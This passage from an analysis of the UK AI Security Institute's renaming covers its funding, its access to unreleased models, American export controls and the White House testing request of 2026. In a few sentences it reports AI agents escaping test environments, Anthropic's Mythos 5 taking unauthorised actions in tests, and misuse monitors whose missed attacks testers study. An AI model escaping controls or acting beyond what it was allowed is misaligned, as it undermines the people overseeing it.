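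Abiri thinks this reasoning is bad even as security policy. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a very short lead. Even a short lead might be decisive, though, if it came at the right moment. Kyle did not make this argument in February 2025. He presented the danger as criminals, hostile states and AI systems that escape control, and rules for developers are an obvious response to all of these. If the new language did weaken the case for a law, the talk of growth seems the likelier reason, because ministers can easily describe a new legal duty as a burden on business.

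### Whether security work lowers safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering while abandoning its standards. They say armed forces are adopting unsafe systems as a result.

The argument starts with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr held that society must decide how much risk it will tolerate before engineers can judge whether a system is safe enough. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also have standard levels of reliability for safety systems, and the strictest allows a system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

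No government has agreed comparable limits for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers have filled the gap with tests of what a model can do in general, which show little about whether a particular system is safe for a particular job. They say defence officials then accept these tests as good enough because they fear losing an arms race with China. Because military standards can influence civilian ones, the damage could spread to infrastructure that everyone uses. They briefly mention the AI Security Institute as an example of a government body whose approach is similar to the American defence department's.

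Critics are right that general tests have limits. An army can't infer from a chatbot's refusal to help make a pathogen that the same model can identify targets reliably. But the institute has never offered its tests as proof of safety, and its founding paper ruled out certifying any system as safe. That disclaimer is only partial protection, because a hurried official might still treat a test as approval.

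The argument about military use is less convincing for Britain. The AI Now Institute also warned, in its statement on the renaming, that frontier models are vulnerable to cyber-attack. The partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory might encourage military use, but it might also help defence scientists find those vulnerabilities first. Nothing Kyle announced in February 2025 gave the institute a role in approving weapons.

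Khlaaf and Myers West also treat the danger from AI systems acting on their own as largely speculative. That view is harder to defend now, because AI agents had broken out of test environments by 2026. The institute was already running general capability tests under its old name. If their criticism of such tests is right, the problem is how the whole field assesses AI, and bringing back the word "safety" would not fix it. Defence engineers usually demand strict evidence for each use of a system, so more contact with them could even raise the institute's standards.

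### What framing does to public opinion

Some critics of AI safety argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Talk of weapons and terrorism might do the same. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about extinction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do and how much it would matter.

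Headlines about existential risk modestly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines did not reduce people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms such as bias, and in the first experiment that belief rose by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, so the earlier one was probably chance. But only the second experiment included British participants (1,500 of its 3,000), and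 Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat it in Britain.

The renaming could still have narrowed the institute's work. If the institute moves ten researchers to bioweapons, it has ten fewer for bias, even though a person can worry about both at once.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages make people want action on AI. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Some of them work for advocacy organisations that want to find effective messages, which is a reason for some caution. If they are right, a government that stops including everyday harms in its account of AI risk is dropping the subjects most likely to make voters demand rules.

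An experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to measuring how an economic argument affects support for regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,029 in Britain. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across all countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety rather than innovation. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of either of the other two features.

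Kyle, however, claimed that safety would lead to innovation, so he did not ask anyone to choose between them. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test that message. Neither they nor Hoes and Gilardi compared a security argument with any other kind. In the results for different uses of AI, people preferred government rules to company rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace. This fits the idea that people accept more state control in matters of security, although policing and warfare differ from office work in many other ways.

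### What British respondents want

Kyle said that the new name matched what the public would expect of the institute, and these studies allow a rough check of that claim. British respondents to Lundgren and Tallberg's survey averaged 5.54 out of 7 when asked whether AI requires regulation, second only to Chinese respondents. Their preference for safety over innovation was among the strongest of the seven countries. They also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones. People with little formal education made up only 3 per cent of the British sample, so Lundgren and Tallberg had to weight some of their answers very heavily, but the overall pattern held without the weighting.

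Kyle could fairly conclude from this that Britons want the state to protect them from AI, but it is weaker support for leaving out bias. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents saw ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the most pressing dangers, well ahead of existential ones. However, nobody asked them to compare bias with terrorism or fraud, and people may worry about a harm without wanting a testing laboratory to deal with it. The category of immediate harms also doesn't fit neatly into Kyle's division, because it includes deepfake pornography, some of which a criminal misuse team might well investigate.

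All these studies measure citizens' views, but ministers and officials set the institute's budget. Lundgren and Tallberg found that elite respondents favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did, so an argument about growth may work better in government than with the public. However, they defined the elite by education, income and occupation, so the group probably included very few people who had negotiated with the Treasury.

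## The record of money and standing in government

In the Spending Review of June 2025, the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. The institute, renamed four months earlier, got £240 million over four years, which was less per year than it was already receiving. If Kyle's language had persuaded the Treasury that the institute deserved more money, the first sign should have come in this review. The large increase came in October 2026, after a change of prime minister and a series of security incidents involving AI models.

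### The institute's budget since 2023

The £100 million that launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 was initial funding, not an annual budget. It is unclear how much of it the taskforce and then the institute spent in each of the next two financial years (April to March).

DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum to Parliament, compares each research body's revised budget with its spending the year before. It lists no 2024/25 spending for the institute, which it says "was established at the start of 2025-26", although ministers had founded it in November 2023. DSIT probably meant that the institute had no line of its own in the research accounts until April 2025, so the apparent rise from nothing to £69 million is a result of bookkeeping.

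Without figures for those two years, it's hard to say whether the institute was already growing when Kyle renamed it. If the first £100 million lasted until March 2025 and the institute spent it evenly, it spent about £50 million a year, and its 2025/26 budget was roughly a third higher. If the money ran out sooner and ministers added more, the budget may not have risen.

The figures are firmer from 2025/26. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published its planned research budgets, which included £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. It later revised the £66 million to £69 million. These are all plans, and DSIT warned that it might move money between years and programmes.

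| Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding for the taskforce that became the institute |
| 2024/25 | None recorded | DSIT dated the institute from April 2025 |
| 2025/26 | £66 million, later £69 million | Planned and revised budgets |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | Planned budget |
| Announced October 2026 | A further £120 million | Period not stated in the announcement |

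The budget for 2025/26 provides little evidence about the effect of the new name, because the government had set DSIT's total for that year in the Autumn Budget of 30 October 2024, more than three months before the renaming. DSIT divided the total among its research bodies later, so officials could have favoured the institute then, but only with money the department already had.

### Less money in a growing budget

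Going from £66 million to £60 million is a 9 per cent cut in cash, or 13 per cent from the revised figure. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices. At 3 per cent, it would be worth about £53 million. The 2 per cent rate may be optimistic, because the chancellor said in *Budget 2026 speech* (Healey, 2026) that inflation had risen instead of falling to its 2 per cent target.

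To preserve the buying power of £66 million at 2 per cent inflation, the government would have had to provide about £277 million over the four years. The settlement was about £37 million less than that. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations". The £66 million may have included one-off costs, which would help explain how a smaller budget in real terms could maintain operations, but the department did not say so. The settlement did not fund growth, although ministers had accepted Clifford's recommendation to grow the institute only five months before the Spending Review.

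Most of DSIT's other research programmes did better than the institute. The department planned to raise its total research budget in real terms. Between 2025/26 and 2029/30, UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, was due to gain 13 per cent in cash, the Met Office 12 per cent and the national academies 8 per cent. Of the nine programmes in DSIT's plans, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes were due to end the period with less money than they started with. DSIT attributed the EU reduction to the winding down of a temporary guarantee scheme and an automatic correction in Britain's agreement with the EU.

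The institute's funding contrasts most sharply with that of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. ARIA's budget was to rise from £184 million to £400 million. A steep rise was to be expected because ARIA was still building up and had spent only about £31 million in 2024/25, but the institute was young too. DSIT promised to look for opportunities to give ARIA even more each year, while the institute's money was for carrying on as before.

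Weather forecasting and the national academies gained funding while the institute lost funding, although nobody had recast their work as security. This casts some doubt on the claim that the framing protected the institute's funding.

The security agencies did better as well. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) named security, health and the economy as the national priorities and raised the intelligence agencies' budget by £600 million in real terms. If the Treasury had come to see the institute as part of national security, the institute would probably have shared at least modestly in that increase.

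The institute's money was presented as spending on growth. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan in full. This is the best evidence from 2025 that the growth framing helped. Ministers wanted to be seen to deliver the plan, and it included a testing body that might otherwise have looked like a luxury. But the institute was in the plan before it was renamed, and other parts of the plan had a stronger claim on growth money. The new Sovereign AI Unit, which was to support British AI companies, got up to £500 million, more than twice the institute's share.

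The Treasury described the review as the first "zero-based" one in nearly 18 years, meaning that departments had to justify their existing spending from scratch, not just their requests for more. A small body with no legal status, like the institute, might well have lost much of its budget. Kyle's argument that it dealt with weapons and crime would have been useful to whoever had to defend it. However, DSIT was dividing up a growing research budget, so it was under less pressure to close something than the word "zero-based" suggests.

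The institute also did not get a ring fence, a Treasury rule that stops a department from using savings in one budget to cover pressures in another without permission. In DSIT's memorandum, the only ring fences for 2025/26 covered depreciation and financial transactions, such as investments in companies. The department was still negotiating a new set with the Treasury. Until they agreed it, DSIT could have used any savings from the institute's budget elsewhere.

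### Closer to the prime minister

The institute's standing in government rose before its budget did. When Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, he moved science and innovation to an enlarged business department and digital services to the culture department. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI, in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet.

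The UK government said that moving the institute to the centre, along with AI strategy and adoption, would help to deliver a "step change" in the civil service's use of AI. It did not attribute the move to the institute's role in security. The AI Taskforce was meant to unlock the opportunities of AI for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Burnham's priorities may have differed from Starmer's, but his government still used the language of growth, so Starmer's departure is a weaker test of that language than it first appears.

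In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake because the department had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation and had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital services. The AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which ran those services. Dunlop also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use, since the government's digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

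Those criticisms are mostly about adoption. A body that tests models for dangerous abilities needs a minister who can get the prime minister's attention when a test goes badly more than it needs to share a department with the people who run government websites. But reorganisation takes up any body's time, and the paperwork was evidently slow. In October 2026, three months after Burnham abolished DSIT, the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of that department.

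The AI minister's rank had also risen. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. He compared the moment to 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors to enforce child labour laws that had been achieving little. The comparison overstates the institute's authority, because it has expertise but none of the inspectors' powers. Narayan did give the institute a larger part in developing technical standards for AI, and said that Britain would make AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027.

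Jade Leung had been the institute's most direct link to the prime minister, as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser to the prime minister.

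Leung worked on both security and growth. Narayan credited her with building up the institute, establishing AI Growth Zones, which are areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure, and securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine. If an official can help a prime minister with both investment and the threat of bioweapons, the prime minister is likely to listen to her on both. Some of the institute's influence may therefore have come from Leung's own usefulness, which is difficult to separate from the effect of how ministers described the institute.

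Staff numbers would be another measure of the institute's standing, but the public figures are too vague to show a trend. Narayan spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in October 2026, and the institute uses similar wording. That figure leaves out other staff and could mean 105 experts or 190.

### The package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £415 million for four programmes under the heading "AI Security":

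- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy.
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to improve Britain's defences.

The extra money for the institute is half as large as its four-year settlement, and more than three times what it would have needed to keep pace with inflation at 2 per cent. The effect on its yearly budget is uncertain because the Treasury did not say what period the money covers, although in the same announcement it promised £10 million "per year" for research on how AI will change jobs. If the institute receives the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will be £100 million a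 year instead of £60 million. If it receives the money over two years, its budget will be £120 million a year and then drop steeply.

The Budget confirmed the sum but did not add to it. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported on Budget day that the chancellor's AI measures came to more than £700 million, including the £120 million the Treasury had already announced for the institute. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that every policy in it is "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031/32, but this general assurance gives no timetable for the institute's money. Healey has promised another Spending Review in 2027, when the government could raise or cut the £60 million a year that the new money adds to.

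The Treasury defended the package with Kyle's argument that AI's economic benefits depend on managing its risks. It added that managing them would give investors the confidence to build in Britain. Koopman reported that the Treasury, using work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

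The HM Treasury announcement cites both security and growth as reasons for giving the institute money. But the estimate is of what AI might add to the economy, and the Treasury's argument depends on how much of that Britain would lose without the £415 million in spending. The Treasury applies the same reasoning to a laboratory, two cyber schemes and the institute, although they may have very different effects on whether a company buys AI. The reasons it gives for funding the institute in particular are more modest: understanding what AI can do, testing new systems and developing technical standards.

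Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the company Valliance, welcomed the emphasis on safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance, which suggests that their confidence depends on more than safety. The institute's tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, might help the government write that guidance, but a firm deciding whether to use AI in its accounts department will probably want to know more than those tests can show.

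Most of the new money also went elsewhere. The institute got a little under a third of the £415 million and about a sixth of the whole AI package. On Budget day Healey added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. This is close to the institute's work on loss of control, and it's not obvious how the two will divide the job. Money attracted by presenting AI as a security problem can go to bodies other than the one that has studied the subject longest.

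By then the government was also using security to justify industrial policy. Healey told Parliament that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI", and promised an approach based on security and on sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. This extended to priority electricity connections for important data centres, partly to keep sensitive public-service and military data in Britain (Chapman, 2026, *UK Budget 2026*). The institute mostly tests American models, so it fits the programme's security aim better than its sovereignty aim.

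OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for free use of their AI models, as much as twice the laboratory's public funding. The laboratory can spend the credits only on those companies' products, and providing them may cost the companies less than their stated value. The Treasury called the offer a vote of confidence in Britain.

None of the credits are for the institute, but it tests both companies' models, so the credits raise the same worry as the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, that the institute might be reluctant to embarrass a partner. The institute therefore has a stronger reason to publish results that the companies dislike, to show outsiders that it is still willing to do so.

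### What the timing allows

The renaming did not quickly bring the institute more money. Its annual budget was set at a smaller amount four months later, and the large increase came 20 months after the renaming. If the new name had impressed the Treasury as the survival reading suggests, the Treasury would most naturally have shown it in the Spending Review, when officials were reconsidering all spending and had declared security a national priority.

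The renaming may still have helped later. An argument that wins no money one year can win it in another, particularly once events seem to support it. By October 2026 ministers had spent 20 months describing the institute as the place where the state learned what dangerous AI could do, and a chancellor with security money to allocate would have found it an easy choice.

Too much else had changed to tell whether the new name brought the extra money. Britain had a new prime minister and a new chancellor, and the institute had moved to the centre of government. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the increase with recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and with growing pressure on governments to respond. Any of these could have led to an increase without the new name. They came within months of each other,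 so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

Ministers' language that month gives some reason to think that the institute would have received the money even if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute. In the announcement of the package, Narayan said that the biosecurity laboratory would help Britain lead the world in "AI safety and security". The Cabinet Office had used the same phrase when announcing Leung's new posts. Whatever trouble the word "safety" caused in Washington, British ministers were using it freely while handing out hundreds of millions of pounds. This is only suggestive, since they may have been relaxed about the word precisely because it was no longer in the institute's name.

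The strongest argument that the renaming helped the institute survive is that without it the institute would have lost far more than £6 million a year, but the budget figures cannot test this. No known document shows the Treasury or DSIT planning a deeper cut, or an official citing the new name to prevent one. DSIT's request to the Treasury before June 2025, the Treasury's first response and any savings options that ministers rejected could settle the question. If those papers showed a plan to halve the institute's budget, £60 million a year would look like a considerable victory. If they showed that DSIT had asked for £60 million from the start, the renaming probably made no difference to the settlement.

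## The record of access to unreleased models

The institute could achieve much less with its money if AI companies refused to let it test their models before release. Access is also a better test of the survival reading than the budget, because the threat to access was obvious. The American government could stop American companies from sharing models with Britain, and in 2026 it did, more than a year after Kyle had given the institute a name that Washington was more likely to accept.

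### How a test before release works

Each test depends on a voluntary agreement, and the detailed terms are usually private. Typically, the company lets the institute's staff send questions and tasks to a nearly finished model over a private connection. The staff test the model with its safeguards in place, and sometimes a version with fewer safeguards. The second test matters because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, and anyone who defeated the safeguards could get the answer.

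In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the institute access to protective systems it had not yet made public, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of an internal model that monitors for misuse. Testers who can read that reasoning can work out why the monitor misses an attack, which makes the weakness easier to fix.

The company gets expert criticism in return. In an April 2026 answer on Westminster Brief, Narayan said the institute assesses safeguards and suggests ways to reduce risks. The company decides whether to take the advice and when to release the model, so it controls how much time the testers have.

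If a company refuses early access, the institute can only test the public version after launch, as any customer could, and by then attackers can look for the same weaknesses. Some companies now give their most powerful models only to chosen partners, which leaves no public version to test.

### Tests under the old name and the new one

The companies promised access before the institute existed. Sunak announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to the British government, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. At Bletchley that November, developers agreed to submit new models for testing.

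Some developers did not keep to what they had agreed. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a May 2024 report by the Commons science committee, which found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons. But when an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given early access to their latest models, Narayan, a minister, replied on Westminster Brief that the government gives no "running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities.

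Access had improved by the end of 2024, before the renaming. The institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December.

The first prominent dispute after the renaming was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, six weeks after Kyle's speech in Munich, and took several weeks to publish details of its safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the March release.

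In Seoul, the companies had promised to explain how governments were involved in testing, if at all, which is weaker than promising to hand over every model in advance. Google had also labelled the March version experimental, and did not release the finished one until June. Google shared the model late if release means the day the public could first use it, but may have shared it in time if release means the finished product. The first meaning is more useful for safety testing, because people can misuse a model as soon as it is public, even if it is labelled experimental.

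Google apparently did better with its next major model. When Narayan declined to answer the question in January 2026, he did not correct its premise that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release. By April 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 models, but that total doesn't show how many tests took place before release or how many models the institute asked for and didn't get.

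| Model | Released | What the institute received |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Anthropic | October 2024 | Access before release |
| o1, OpenAI | December 2024 | Access before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Access after the first public version |
| Gemini 3, Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Access before release |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | April 2026 | Access, with results published that month |
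| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic | June 2026 | Access before release, for a short time |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Late summer 2026 | Access before release |
| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | No access before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic; GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly no access before release |

Much less is known about other developers. The January 2026 question also covered xAI and Meta, but Narayan said nothing about either. The American government's testers had an agreement with xAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but ministers have not announced a British one. The AI Security Institute has also tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download these, so the institute can test them without permission, but only after their release.

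### Whether the findings changed anything

Narayan said in April 2026 that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" before models go on sale, but he gave no example. OpenAI's September 2025 account is better evidence, because the company said it had fixed weaknesses that the institute reported. However, a company is more likely to publicise advice it took than advice it ignored.

Lack of time is part of the problem. If testers find a way round a safeguard three days before launch and the company takes two days to repair it, they have only one day to test the repair. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At a hearing on 8 July, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard said that the institute had been unable to verify that the model's final configuration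 worked. He added that the institute's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results because time was so short.

Narayan disputed this, told the committee that the institute had carried out a "pretty full set" of evaluations, and offered to send details. Both could be right, since the institute could have measured a model's capabilities quite thoroughly without having time to check the final version of its safeguards. But Maynard's complaint is more worrying, because the safeguards that matter to the public are those in the model the company releases.

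Parliament has had trouble checking for itself. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its July request for a meeting. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users in time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

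If the security framing had given Britain special standing in Washington, it should have helped here. The institute was a government security body in a close ally, and it had already tested both models. Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The request appears to have been for British users in general, so the refusal doesn't prove that Washington considered the institute separately and turned it down.

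Ministers have not said whether the institute kept its own access while the models were withdrawn. A minister's statement to the Lords on 16 June, in the debate on Westminster Brief, concerned only the tests before launch. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, said at the July hearing that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models "in recent weeks", and Narayan did not contradict him.

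The order's terms suggest that the institute lost access, because most of its staff are presumably foreign nationals under American law and there is no public sign of a licence for them. A private arrangement is possible, but ministers would have had an obvious reason to mention it when MPs were asking whether Britain could rely on the Americans, though they may have agreed to keep it secret.

The gap was short, because the Commerce Department lifted the order at the end of June, less than three weeks after imposing it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called this a volatile approach to controlling American AI. In August the institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests, so it had the model again by then. Because the order came after the launch, it did not directly test whether companies would keep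 sharing models before release; a direct test came in September.

### The White House request of September 2026

On 3 August Narayan told Sandle, a Reuters reporter, that the institute had access before release to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that Britain was the only country besides the United States with such access. The claim is hard to check because the agreements are private, but it is consistent with events in Europe. The EU's cyber-security agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and about three months after the model's release.

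Within a month of the interview, Anthropic had released a major model, Mythos 5.1, without showing it to the institute. The release began on 1 September and was limited to approved partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the Financial Times' description of this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That description is too strong, given what MPs found in 2024 and what Google said about Gemini 2.5 Pro. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claimed only that it was a first for Anthropic. In reply, the Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week.

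Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that the request affected the models the two companies had launched two days earlier.

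The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to the administration's worries about cyber-security after a series of incidents. There is some logic to this, because a model that is good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who hasn't yet fixed them, and the country that sees it first has the most time to do so. But this reasoning applies equally to every foreign tester, so expertise in security does not get a foreign body earlier access.

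An American official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, it is odd that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra. The American agencies may have finished with that model first, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

The White House reversed its position by 11 October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Narayan, following a report in the Telegraph. Butcher describes the original instruction as an order, while most other accounts call it a request. The companies could legally have declined a request, but they had good reason not to treat one as optional, because in June they had seen Washington take two models off the market with one letter.

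The gap is usually given as 17 days, counted from the Politico report to the reversal. For Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, it was 40 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers may now give Britain early access without angering the administration. They are not obliged to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't take its access for granted and should build up work that does not depend on it, such as helping British testing firms to grow.

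### Why companies open their models

The first promises of access came 20 months before the institute was renamed, so the new name cannot explain how access began. It is also unclear whether the name improved access afterwards. The institute had access to some unreleased models in 2024 and, by Narayan's account, to nearly all of the main ones by the summer of 2026. But the improvement had started before the renaming, and Google was late in sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro just after it.

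Narayan told MPs that Britain had kept its "very tenuous" access "as a result of capability, not statute". For example, the institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three out of ten attempts. Such a result would be useful to a company and to other governments. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that several countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested the model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that the institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

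Companies stopped giving the institute access in September and resumed in October, both times following a change in the White House's position. The institute's scientists were no less skilled in between, and its name stayed the same. Skill explains why a company would want the institute's help, but not why access stopped and resumed. American permission therefore looks like a condition of access, whatever else makes companies want to cooperate.

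The security framing may have made that permission easier to get if Kyle's partnerships with defence and intelligence bodies gave Narayan better arguments in October, but the published accounts don't say what he argued. The institute also had close links with intelligence before 2025, and they were still strong later, but neither the partnerships nor these links prevented the interruption. One of its interim directors, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to the institute.

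Security thinking may have put the institute's access at risk. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the June controls may be the start of a wider move to treat AI development as a security matter. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued in September that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, British testing of American models could look like an attempt to govern them from abroad. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that by July the administration was already approving the partners that could use the most restricted models. American officials had their own reasons to treat powerful models as strategic goods, so it would be unfair to blame Kyle for this.

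Kyle's promise that the institute would stay out of free speech issues does not seem to have helped much either. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software sooner if it were not "the global leader in censorship". He was objecting to British law on online speech, which Kyle's promise could not change. Byrne was only one commentator, and there is no sign that the White House shared his view.

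Companies may also cooperate to avoid a law. Some held back in early 2024 under a Conservative government that preferred voluntary commitments, and access improved later that year, after Labour had promised binding rules. The timing fits the idea that the prospect of a law encouraged cooperation, but two tests are limited evidence, and the institute was also becoming more capable. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain would still consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. The AI Security Institute said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, would instead give a regulator the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

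The best evidence on whether testers need a security label to get access comes from outside government. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, much the same access as its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

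None of the four is a state security body. METR's work also has a clearer public record than most of the institute's. In October, METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs when testers arrived in the summer. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

The comparison is imperfect because METR is American, so the White House had no reason to treat it as a foreign partner, and because the companies made these agreements after a year of alarming incidents, when they badly needed outside approval. Apollo Research is a better comparison because Cavanaugh and Camilleri count it as part of Britain's testing industry. If OpenAI will embed a firm like that, a security label is evidently not necessary for deep access. The label may still help with tests that need classified knowledge, but the institute could already draw on that knowledge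 under its old name.

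## What the institute studied before and after the renaming

Companies gave the institute access to models under both its names, but critics of the renaming say the institute now looks for fewer kinds of harm. The fullest public record of its work is its blog, where it announces papers, tests, grants and partnerships. AISI published 97 posts there between February 2024 and October 2026, 25 before the renaming and 72 after. None of the 97 is about bias, judging by their titles and summaries.

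### A count of the blog

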